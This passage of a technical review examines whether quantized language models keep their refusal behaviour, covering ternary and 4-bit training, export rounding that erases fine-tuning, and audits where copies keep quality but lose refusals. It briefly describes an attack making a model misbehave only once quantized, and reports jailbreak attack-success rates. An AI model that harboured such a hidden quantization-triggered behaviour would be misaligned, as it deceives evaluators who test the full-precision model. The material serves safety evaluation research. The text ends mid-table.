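$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_q}\cdot\frac{\partial W_q}{\partial W} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_q}.$$

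The straight-through estimator makes this possible by replacing $\partial W_q/\partial W$, which is almost always zero, with 1.

The BitNet models, which Microsoft researchers developed, use a simple rule for three-valued (ternary) weights. Let $a$ be the average absolute value of the weights in a matrix. Each weight $w$ gets the code

$$q = \text{round}\left(\text{clamp}(w/a;\,-1,\,1)\right),$$

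and the network computes with $a \cdot q$. A weight's code is therefore nonzero only if the weight is larger in size than $a/2$.

A matrix with the four weights 0.90, −0.30, 0.05 and −0.55 has a scale $a$ of 0.45, the average of their absolute values. The threshold is half of that, 0.225, so the codes are 1, −1, 0 and −1, and the network computes with 0.45, −0.45, 0 and −0.45. If a larger third weight would lower the loss and each update adds 0.01 to its master copy, the codes stay the same for about 20 updates. During those updates, the network changes only because $a$ gradually rises from 0.45 to 0.50, which also raises the threshold to 0.25. Then the third code switches from 0 to 1. After training, the developer can ship the codes and $a$ without the master weights.

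The straight-through estimator is an approximation, and training can become unstable with very few bits. *Bit-by-Bit* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss spiked when models were trained directly at very low precision. Training was more stable when it started at 8 bits and went down to 4 and then 2, and when the precision of the weights was reduced before that of the activations.

### BitNet and the cost of native training

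*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens. The 1.58 in the name is $\log_2 3$, the number of bits needed to choose among three values. The model also rounds activations entering its linear layers to 8 bits, with a separate step size for each token.

After pretraining, the model was fine-tuned on example conversations and then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. The stated aims of DPO were helpfulness and safety. Because rounding is built into the linear layers, the model presumably learned any safety behavior with ternary weights in place, as the argument requires. However, none of the reported benchmarks measures refusal.

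They compared BitNet with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with two copies of Qwen that others had rounded to 4 bits after training.

| | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16-bit | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ 4-bit | Qwen2.5-1.5B, AWQ 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, without embeddings | 0.4 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.17 | 60.25 | 58.06 | 57.43 |
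| GSM8K | 58.38 | 56.79 | 50.57 | 50.64 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 53.48 | 50.12 | 47.84 | 45.44 |
| Average | 55.01 | 55.72 | 52.15 | 51.17 |

BitNet had a better average than either 4-bit copy and used less memory, but it scored more than 4 points below both on MMLU. The two families differ in size, training data and much else, so we can't tell from the table how much native training contributed to these results. Its advantage over conversion looks larger when the converted models also use ternary weights. Across 11 benchmarks, BitNet averaged 60.68, while two ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 50.76 and 49.75 after conversion to ternary weights.

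Nargund and Shukla made a closer comparison by training the same 132-million-parameter network on the same children's stories, once with ternary weights and once with 32-bit weights. Perplexity on new stories was 58.42 for the ternary version and 28.25 for the 32-bit version, even though the 32-bit version overfitted badly. The model was very small and had little training data, so the gap is weak evidence about larger ones.

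At 7 billion parameters the differences are much smaller. *Quartet* (2025) reports a perplexity of 16.40 with 16-bit training, 17.77 with native 4-bit training and 18.19 with 4-bit rounding after training. Native training avoided about a quarter of the increase caused by rounding, but the model still predicts text worse than a 16-bit one. The main argument for native training is that it leaves no unexamined change between testing and release.

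### One set of weights for several bit-widths

A native 4-bit model suits one format, but phones, laptops and servers can each need a different one. In *Quantization Robust Federated Learning for Efficient Inference on Heterogeneous Devices*, Gupta, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) note that ordinary QAT models can get significantly worse at bit widths they weren't trained for, including full precision. Even matching the bit width may not be enough. The image classifier that Shkolnik and colleagues trained with 4-bit rounding failed when the step size changed by 2%.

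Multi-precision training tries to cover several widths at once. In Matryoshka quantization, named after the Russian nesting dolls, the low-bit models sit inside the high-bit one. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) explains that this works because of how computers write integers, since the leading 4 bits of an 8-bit code form a 4-bit code, and its leading 2 bits form a 2-bit code. Xu, Gu and colleagues use the same property. Removing the last $k$ bits from a code $c$ leaves the shorter code

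$$c_k = \lfloor c / 2^k \rfloor,$$

and the network then computes with the weight $2^k s\, c_k$, where $s$ is the step size of the original grid.

For example, the 8-bit code 182 is 10110110 in binary. Its first four bits, 1011, are 11, which stands for 11 × 16 = 176 on the original scale. Its first two bits, 10, are 2, which stands for 2 × 64 = 128. The same stored weight is therefore 182, 176 or 128 steps, depending on whether the user keeps eight, four or two bits.

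Training has to make all of these versions work. *MatGPTQ* (2026) describes a loss that adds up the errors at a fixed set of widths $R$. In full, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}(W) = \sum_{r \in R} \lambda_r \, \mathcal{L}\big(F(Q(W, r), x),\, y\big).$$

Here $Q(W, r)$ is the model's weights cut to $r$ bits, $F$ is the forward pass on an input $x$, $y$ is the target, and $\lambda_r$ sets how much each bit width counts. With $R = \{8, 4, 2\}$, every update is a compromise between three models that share their weights. Raising $\lambda_2$ favors the 2-bit model but may make the other two worse.

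Training one model for several bit widths can reduce its quality. *WinQ* (2026) reports preliminary experiments with a LLaMA model of about 1 billion parameters, trained jointly at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits with the computing budget of a single-width run. Adding noise during training brought the joint model much closer in quality to models trained separately for each width.

In principle, a developer could put refusal examples into the joint loss, so that the model learns to refuse at every width in $R$. Published methods don't do this. Xu, Gu and colleagues, for instance, train each block of the network to reproduce the outputs of the original 16-bit block on 4,096 samples of general text. A close match should preserve refusals, but the loss doesn't prioritize them, and the match is poorest at 2 bits.

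A "Matryoshka" model isn't necessarily jointly trained either. *MatGPTQ* produces the same kind of nested model by rounding a finished one without further training. With either method, the developer hasn't prepared for 3-bit weights or a different way of choosing the scales unless the original set included them.

### Models released in 4-bit formats

Native ternary models remain fairly small, but several large open-weight releases since 2025 have used 4-bit formats in training. Most of them use QAT only in the later stages. They tend to be mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks (the experts). The experts hold most of the weights, so rounding them accounts for most of the memory savings.

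OpenAI's gpt-oss models come close to the ideal case. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it post-trained both models with their expert weights, which make up over 90% of the parameters, in MXFP4. This 4-bit floating-point format takes 4.25 bits per weight because each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale. OpenAI also taught the models to refuse during post-training, using a method called deliberative alignment. On its download page, *gpt-oss-120b*, OpenAI says that all evaluations used the same MXFP4 quantization. It is unclear whether rounding was active throughout refusal training or began partway through post-training.

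Moonshot AI took a similar approach with *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a 1-trillion-parameter model. According to the model's page, Moonshot applied QAT during post-training, with 4-bit integer weights in the expert layers, and reported every benchmark result at that precision. The page doesn't mention safety training, and none of its benchmarks tests refusal. By January 2026, LMSYS (2026) had built an open-source version of the technique for reinforcement learning, inspired by Moonshot's report.

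Google used a different order for its Gemma models. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) describes about 5,000 steps of QAT that trained the rounded model to match the unquantized checkpoint's token probabilities. This reduced by 54% the perplexity increase caused by rounding to Q4_0, a common 4-bit GGUF type. In June 2026, Google released similar checkpoints for Gemma 4, described in *Gemma 4 QAT models*.

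The Gemma 3 recipe applies QAT to an existing model, so safety training presumably came first. If the QAT text includes harmful requests and the original model's refusals, training the rounded model to match the original's probabilities should teach it to refuse them too. If the text is all harmless, refusal isn't trained directly and depends on how much of the original model's behavior carries over. Yvinec and Culliton don't describe the text they used. Nearly half of the perplexity increase caused by rounding also remained after QAT, so the rounded model did not match the original exactly.

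| Release | Low-bit weights | When rounding entered training | Refusal or safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Ternary, in linear layers | From the start | DPO partly for safety, presumably with ternary weights |
| gpt-oss | MXFP4, in experts | Post-training | Also in post-training; exact overlap unclear |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4-bit integers, in experts | Post-training | Not described on the model page |
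| Gemma 3 QAT | Q4_0 and other formats | After the unquantized checkpoint | Presumably before QAT |

Of these four, only BitNet and gpt-oss give reasonable grounds to think the model learned to refuse with its final low-bit weights. How often such models refuse has to be measured separately.

### What users do with the weights

The argument applies only to the file the developer tested, and many users run a different one. Yvinec and Culliton point readers to community versions of Gemma 3, which often use PTQ. Google publishes unquantized copies of its Gemma 4 QAT weights so that others can convert them. TheStageAI, for example, compressed them again into its own format for *gemma 4 E4B it qat*, a package for Apple devices.

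People also convert models whose developers released 4-bit weights. AMD rounds Kimi-K2.5 again, from its native W4A16 format to W4A8, with new scales for the weights. For *GPT-OSS-120B modelopt NVFP4 repack*, the user daeunj converted someone else's 16-bit copy of gpt-oss-120b to NVFP4, another 4-bit format. The page describes the result as experimental. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model that used QAT for both 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, also has a converted version, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*.

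Unpacking 4-bit weights into a 16-bit format changes them little or not at all, because the finer format can represent almost the same values. Rounding them to a different grid can change them more. For example, if the original grid has a step of 0.10, weights of 0.30 and 0.70 become 0.32 and 0.64 on a grid with a step of 0.16. The network wasn't trained with these new errors, and the refusal tests didn't cover them. Native 4-bit training might make a model more tolerant of such changes or, as with the image classifier above, less tolerant.

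A user can also round the activations or the key-value cache without changing the weights. Kimi K2 Thinking has 4-bit weights, but its QAT didn't cover the activations or the cache. The model that lost 15.2% of its refusals in the experiment by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou had a 4-bit cache. A guarantee based on training therefore has to specify the exact format of the weights, activations and cache.

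### Fine-tuning that disappears on export

Even a developer who wants to ship exactly what they trained can fail to. During fine-tuning, the program updates high-precision master weights and rounds them as it goes. An export program then rounds the master weights again to make the final file, and may round them slightly differently.

Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, studied this in three families of ternary models: Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-E, and OpenBMB's BitCPM. In each case, the documented export first converts the master weights from 32 bits to bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Near the threshold at which a ternary code changes, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.4% to 0.8% apart.

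That gap can be wide enough to undo training. Suppose the threshold between codes 0 and 1 is 0.2992, and the nearest bf16 numbers are 0.2988 and 0.3008. A weight that starts at 0.2988 has code 0. Fine-tuning moves it to 0.2995, which changes the code to 1. Conversion to bf16 then rounds the weight back to 0.2988, so the exported code is 0.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned each model for 300 steps on GSM8K and compared its answers on 512 problems before and after export. Strict accuracy counted an answer only if it was in the format taught during fine-tuning. A second score used the last number in the reply, whatever the format.

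| Model | Learning rate | Strict accuracy before export | Strict accuracy after export | Change in last-number accuracy | Code changes undone by bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E-1B | 0.000003125 | 58.79% | 0.78% | −11.72 points | 96.3% (0 to ±1 only) |
| Falcon-E-1B | 0.0005 | 15.82% | 16.21% | +0.20 points | 0.6% (0 to ±1 only) |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 0.000003125 | 36.13% | 0.39% | −23.05 points | 95.3% |
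| BitCPM-0.5B | 0.0001 | 26.37% | 26.56% | +0.20 points | 4.0% |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 0.0001 | 58.40% | 30.86% | +7.62 points | Not measured |

Small learning rates left most changed weights just past the threshold, where rounding could return them to their starting values. In Falcon-E, 91.2% of the weights whose codes had changed from 0 to 1 or −1 were within a quarter of a bf16 step of the threshold. The loss of strict accuracy recurred in all three models with three new random seeds each, and on 607 more problems.

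The effect didn't always appear, though. When Sahai and colleagues doubled Falcon-E's lowest learning rate, the exported model scored 6.25 points higher than the model before export. When they kept the lowest rate but trained for 1,200 steps, they detected no difference between the two. They chose the lowest rate to study the effect and don't present it as typical.

The loss also looks different on the two scores. After export, Falcon-E used the trained answer format in 21.7% of replies, down from 97.1%, but 47.07% of its replies still ended with the right number, well above the rate before fine-tuning. BitNet's last-number accuracy even rose. Sahai and colleagues caution that their scores can't cleanly separate a loss of format from a loss of ability.

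They tested two remedies. The first writes the ternary codes from training directly into the final file. The second adjusts the bf16 weights just enough for the unmodified export program to produce those codes. For all three models, the data ruled out a loss of more than 4 points of strict accuracy with either remedy. The failure therefore comes from the export software and is not an inevitable result of using ternary weights.

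None of these experiments tested refusal, so any application to safety training is an inference. Preference training often uses very low learning rates, which is one reason for concern. Ma and colleagues used 0.0000002 for BitNet's DPO stage, a 500th of the rate at which Sahai and colleagues saw the same model lose accuracy on export. Such a stage could change the weights so little that rounding to bf16 erases the changes. But the number of training steps also matters, and a model can learn through parts of the network that aren't ternary. In another run by Sahai and colleagues, which kept BitNet's master weights in bf16 throughout, strict accuracy rose by 55.86 points even though every ternary code was the same at the end as at the start.

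It is also unclear how Microsoft made the packed BitNet model it released. Sahai and colleagues rounded Microsoft's published bf16 master weights and found that 1.53% of the resulting codes differed from those in the packed model. They couldn't reconstruct the original export, so this mismatch doesn't show that BitNet lost any safety training.

If export did undo small changes, the effect on refusal would depend on what the fine-tuning had taught. A developer who added refusals in a light final stage of training might ship a model without them. Someone who accidentally weakened a safe chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on other data might get some of them back.

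Comparing the exported codes with those from training takes seconds, and Sahai and colleagues recommend doing it before any other test. Even when the codes match, the replies can differ. Both remedies reproduced every ternary code, but the exported models gave word-for-word the same answer on only some of the 512 problems, because other parameters and the arithmetic differed slightly. A developer who wants to know how often the shipped model refuses has to run the refusal tests on the exported file, with the software that users will run.

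## The case that refusal degrades independently of perplexity

The sceptical argument is that refusal has very little influence on what training and quantization optimize, even in a model trained to round well. A language model's training loss is an average over all the tokens in its training text, and many quantizers are designed to keep each layer's output close to the original on a sample of ordinary text.

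### Why an average can miss refusal

Suppose one in 10,000 tokens of a test text decides whether a reply is a refusal, and rounding lowers the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on the token rises by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss rises by only 0.00022, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.002. The usual test texts are Wikipedia articles, which contain almost no refusals, so their perplexity may not reflect the change at all.

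Perplexity can even improve as the effects of safety training disappear. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.14 to 7.23. It also raised the model's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behavior, from 50.3% to 62.6%. If quantization reversed the fine-tuning, perplexity would improve to 6.14 while SafetyBench accuracy fell back to 50.3%.

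Quantizers that use sample text could have a similar problem. GPTQ, for example, chooses rounded weights $\hat{W}$ so that a layer's outputs change as little as possible on the sample inputs $x$. With $\Delta = \hat{W} - W$, the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta x\|^2 = \text{tr}\left(\Delta\,\Sigma\,\Delta^\top\right), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[x x^\top\right].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how large the sample inputs are along each direction. If the refusal direction $r$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, errors along it add $\lambda\|\Delta r\|^2$ to the total error. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an error along $r$ counts a hundredth as much as the same error along a direction with $\lambda = 1$, so the quantizer can leave it there with little effect on the total. This requires ordinary text to produce small activations along the refusal direction,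 which is plausible but doesn't follow from the algebra.

Further training after compression does not always restore refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports on a Qwen model that refused 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning, which compresses a model by removing parts of it. Further training with safety examples restored this behavior, but training without them left the model refusing only 50%. Its refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 51% before pruning to 6%, so some of the lost refusals were unnecessary.

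Neither a kurtosis penalty nor Muon adds a term for refusal to the training loss.

### Copies that kept their quality and lost refusals

Audits from 2024 reached different conclusions. Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) summarize that 2024 study as finding moderate quantization largely benign, in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Zhichao Xu and colleagues argued in *Beyond Perplexity* that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of a compressed model. In the same year, Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it. Their result is weak evidence about ordinary quantization, but it proves that tests of a full-precision model can miss how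 the quantized version will behave.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether good quality scores can justify skipping a safety test. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format. It includes six models from four families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, at up to seven levels of GGUF precision, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies at 4 bits.

Each combination answered 735 quality prompts, which asked for summaries, code, creative writing and answers to questions. The main quality scores were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a reply with a reference text, and a measure of coherence. Another 468 prompts tested safety, using harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and questions that invite common falsehoods or social bias. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, judged the replies.

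Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality drops by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate drops by at least 10. Nine of the 45 quantized copies fit this definition, and a tenth came close.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (about 3 bits) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
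| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | −2.12 (near miss) | −11.36 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The table lists seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies as hidden dangers. Two others, both copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality test would have caught them.

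These results are good evidence that developers need to test refusal even when BERTScore looks fine. They are weaker evidence about perplexity, which the audit doesn't report. Llama 3.2 1B's BERTScore rose by more than 8 points after rounding, but this may be because its replies became closer to the reference texts in length or format. Rounding probably didn't make the model better, and its perplexity could have risen considerably at the same time.

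Some of the losses also depend on how refusals are counted. The table uses what Kadadekar calls direct refusal. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S copy's refusal rate changed by more than 8.18 points, so the one in the table would miss the 10-point threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that all ten cases kept their classification when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled the replies. The largest losses appear under either measure, with judged refusal still changing by up to 56.82 points among the AWQ copies and 51.36 among the GPTQ copies.

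Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Mixed signs are what one would expect if the two measures were unrelated within a model, or if the relation were too weak to detect in a handful of copies. If independent coin tosses decided the signs of the six correlations in a pairing, all six would match only one time in 32. The mixed signs show that quality was not a dependable guide to safety in this sample, but they don't show that better quality makes some models less safe.

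Kadadekar then examined the AWQ and GPTQ copies for a cause. The refusal direction had barely moved, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every copy. Kadadekar also identified "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each examined layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, which supports the idea that rounding can damage refusal more than average performance. But the ratio didn't differ detectably between the copies that lost refusals and those that kept them, so it can't explain which copies fail.

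This is one researcher's study of fairly small models. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, but no human checked the labels. The GGUF copies ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ copies, so part of the difference between formats could come from something other than rounding, such as how each program prepares the prompt.

### Perplexity beside a safety score

Wee and colleagues quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, and they do report perplexity. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. DuQuant, QuaRot and OSTQuant, like SpinQuant, transform a finished model before rounding it.

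| Method | Perplexity | Average of 11 general benchmarks | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit) | 7.23 | 68.03 | 62.6 |
| Simple rounding | 118.39 | 34.92 | 37.5 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.45 | 36.6 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.31 | 51.6 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.02 | 54.8 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.57 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.32 | 57.5 |
| CAQ (their method) | 8.41 | 65.54 | 60.1 |

Wee and colleagues conclude that perplexity and safety are decoupled, but the six existing methods rank in almost the same order on both measures. Only simple rounding and GPTQ change places, and both severely damage the model. The order differs in one place for Llama 2 7B and not at all for Qwen2 7B. Methods that handled outliers better had higher safety scores, as the optimistic view predicts.

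The evidence that safety and perplexity can change separately comes from CAQ, which adds an objective to OSTQuant. The objective pulls the quantized model's token probabilities toward those of the fine-tuned model and pushes them away from those of the model before fine-tuning. The push is strongest on the tokens where those two models disagree most. Perplexity was slightly worse than with OSTQuant in all three models, but SafetyBench accuracy was higher by 2.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in Llama 2 7B and 0.3 in Qwen2 7B. So a quantizer can preserve some safety-related ability that perplexity doesn't reflect. The 2.6-point gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of the push using the same model and benchmark, and neighbouring settings scored one or two points lower.

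A bigger difficulty is that SafetyBench tests whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about safety, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, measured both. When they rounded Llama 3.1 8B's weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, its SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. But on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, the share of harmful replies rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

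### Quantization that includes training

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, for Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B with four quantization methods. AQLM quantizes a finished model and then fine-tunes it, LLM-QAT is a form of quantization-aware training, and QLoRA trains a small add-on to a quantized model. AWQ involves no fine-tuning.

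The table gives attack success for Llama 2 when the training examples came from UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. MT-Bench scores the general quality of a chat model's replies.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | MT-Bench at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.3% (not quantized) | – | – | – | 6.65 |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% | 6.40 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% | 6.71 |
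| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% | 6.40 |

With LLM-QAT, refusal seems to have degraded on its own, since attack success rose from 0.3% to 16.9% while the MT-Bench score went up slightly. Nearly all of the increase in attack success was already there at 8 bits, where rounding error is much smaller. This suggests that the extra training caused most of it, and that rounding became important mainly below 4 bits. The researchers would have needed a 16-bit model trained on the same examples to separate the two effects, but the baselines don't include one.

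Either explanation should worry a developer who applies QAT to a finished chat model, as Google did with Gemma 3. The training text also strongly affects refusal. When Chen and colleagues replaced the harmless examples with ten that taught the model to comply, attacks on the 4-bit LLM-QAT model succeeded 82.9% of the time.

They list an attack success of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama 2, but they obtained it by varying how the model samples its words. This makes refusals less reliable even without quantization, and the original model scored 25.1% under the same sampling settings. Across six settings, AWQ raised attack success by 4.5 to 17.3 points in Llama 2 and by 5.7 to 7.5 points in Gemma. Most of the increase in both models also appeared at 8 bits, which other audits generally don't find.

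Chen and colleagues also showed that the loss can be repaired. Their method uses DPO, with the original model's replies as preferred and the quantized model's replies as rejected, and changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. It reduced the attack success rate at 4 bits to 1.8%, so a 4-bit model can evidently still refuse if it is trained to.

### Why the audits disagree

Other researchers have found much smaller effects, including in some of the same formats.

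| Audit | Models | 4-bit format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, 1–7B | AWQ, GPTQ | Refusal down 12 to 68 points in seven of 11 copies with stable quality |
| Kadadekar | The same six | Q4_K_M (GGUF) | Judged refusal changed by at most 2.73 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Two, 7B | AWQ | Attack success up 4.5 to 17.3 points under varied sampling |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Three, 7–8B | AWQ, GPTQ | Under 5 points in either direction on English harmful requests |
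| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, under 2B | NF4 | Non-refusal changed by between −1.2 and +18.5 points |

Llama 3.2 1B is the most striking case, losing more than 60 points of refusal with both AWQ and GPTQ in Kadadekar's audit. Abbas and colleagues also used AdvBench prompts, but quantized the model with NF4, a format built into a popular software library, and found a change of only 0.4 points. All three formats use 4-bit weights, so bit-width can't explain the difference, but the quantizer or the software around it might.

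One possible explanation is that AWQ and GPTQ fit the rounding to sample text and NF4 doesn't, which would match the eigenvalue argument above. But other results don't follow this pattern. Al Hakim's AWQ and GPTQ copies preserved refusal well in English, while refusal in SmolLM2 1.7B fell 18.5 points under NF4. That model and the 360-million-parameter version account for about three quarters of the average loss across Abbas and colleagues' eight models.

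In most audits, refusal changes little at 8 bits. Judged refusal changed by no more than 2.6 points in any 8-bit GGUF copy in Kadadekar's audit. Abbas and colleagues found a significant 8-bit change in only one of their models, which refused more after quantization.

The effect of quantization on safety also depends on the language of the prompt. Al Hakim and colleagues tested this with MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful instructions. GPTQ reduced Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe replies by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. The test doesn't count irrelevant or nonsensical replies as safe, so some of the Arabic drop may come from the model getting worse at Arabic rather than refusing less. Even so, an English-only audit would have missed the larger drops in Korean and Arabic.

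Some of the disagreement comes from how refusals are counted. A detector that makes the same mistakes at every precision can make a real change look smaller, but it can't create one. If its error rate changes with quantization, it can show a change when there is none. Suppose a model and its quantized copy both refuse 80% of prompts, and a phrase search catches 95% of the original's refusals but only 85% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently. The measured rates would be 76% and 68%, an apparent drop of 8 points even though the true rates are equal.

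Abbas and colleagues compared such a phrase search with the labels of two human annotators. At 4 bits, refusal fell by an average of 4.7 points according to the search, even after they had corrected it, but by 3.6 points according to their estimate from the human labels, which also showed a 2.6-point rise in harmful compliance. Phrase search may also overstate the losses in Kadadekar's figures, because the copies that lost the most refusals also tended to open their remaining ones in more varied ways. This could explain part of a 12-point loss, but could hardly explain a 60-point loss.

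Other audits also report mixed results. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently safest, while Prasad and Pal (2026) found little change at 4 bits and some models that refused more. According to Abbas and colleagues, sampling temperature had a larger effect than 4-bit quantization in Prasad and Pal's study. In Kaya's own experiments, neither bits per weight nor the likelihood of text predicted which quantized copies would change.

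The sceptical view requires only that some quantized copies lose many refusals without a matching loss of quality. Kadadekar's largest cases support this well, and Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's result for the 4-bit key-value cache supports it for perplexity in particular. This evidence doesn't show that quantization generally makes models refuse less.

### A poor proxy can still share a cause

Suppressing outliers reduces rounding error, which can damage both perplexity and refusal. It may therefore help preserve refusal even if perplexity is a poor guide to how well refusal survives.

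In the Llama 3.1 results above, perplexity falls from 60.80 with GPTQ to 8.29 with OSTQuant, and SafetyBench accuracy rises by about 21 points. Perplexity also improves between QuaRot and SpinQuant, but the safety score barely changes. An audit that compares only good quantizers covers a narrow range of rounding error, which makes it hard to see a shared cause of higher perplexity and lower safety scores.

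A simple model of refusal leads to the same conclusion. Suppose rounding shifts the activations along the refusal direction by a random amount, and the language model switches from refusing a prompt to complying if the shift toward compliance exceeds a margin of 1. If the shifts follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the language model complies with about 16% of the prompts it used to refuse. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 2.3%, and halving it again reduces it to 0.003%. All three compressed copies could have perplexities close to the original's, so a developer who halved the rounding error might preserve many refusals with almost no change in perplexity.

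Experiments give this picture some support. Kaya, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks the margins of a model's decisions, by different amounts for different kinds of decision. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that quantization changed 10% to 20% of the answers that a model had been very uncertain about and, on most tests, under 2% of the confident ones. On one test, models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, and fewer than 1% of those answers changed. These were questions about social bias, but a firm refusal may be similarly hard to change.

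The model assumes that shifts are random and shrink in proportion to the overall error. If training reduced the error everywhere except along the refusal direction, perplexity would improve but refusals would still be lost.

It also matters which error the developer reduces. Most of the refusal losses above occurred in copies with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and Nrusimha and colleagues found that suppressing activation outliers improved perplexity little in that setting. When outliers do break a model, the failure may be obvious. Al Hakim and colleagues used SmoothQuant to round Gemma 7B's weights and activations to 8 bits, and every reply came out invalid or irrelevant, which they attribute to spikes in the activations. Their classifiers scored this as a 100% attack success rate, although the model could no longer answer anything. Any quality test would have caught that copy, whereas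 the copies described as hidden dangers in Kadadekar's audit still produced good text, so their lost refusals may have little to do with outliers.

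## Whether outlier measures predict the damage from quantization

The case for suppressing outliers depends on models with smaller outliers losing less ability when rounded to 4 bits. The two models that Park and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens fit this pattern. But they also differed in optimizer, normalization and embeddings, so lower kurtosis may not be the only reason the outlier-safe model held up better. If outliers determine the damage, ranking any group of models by kurtosis should predict which will lose the most ability. Two experiments allow such a ranking, which fails to predict the losses in one and only partly predicts them in the other.

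### Six optimizers at the same loss

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD and Scion. At each size, they picked checkpoints with the same validation loss, so that no optimizer began with a better model. They then rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits. Each row had its own step size, set by the largest value in the row, and they did nothing to reduce the effect of outliers.

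The study measured outliers by kurtosis and by the max-to-median ratio, which is the largest activation divided by the median one. Of the six optimizers, Muon produced models with the lowest ratio and Shampoo produced models with the highest. If the ratio predicted the damage from quantization, Muon's models should have degraded the least and Shampoo's the most.

The table gives average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 33. The columns for rounding after training use the loss-matched checkpoints, while the other columns use each optimizer's best settings.

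| Optimizer | 760M, 16-bit | 760M, rounded after training | 760M, trained with 4-bit rounding | 1.5B, rounded after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
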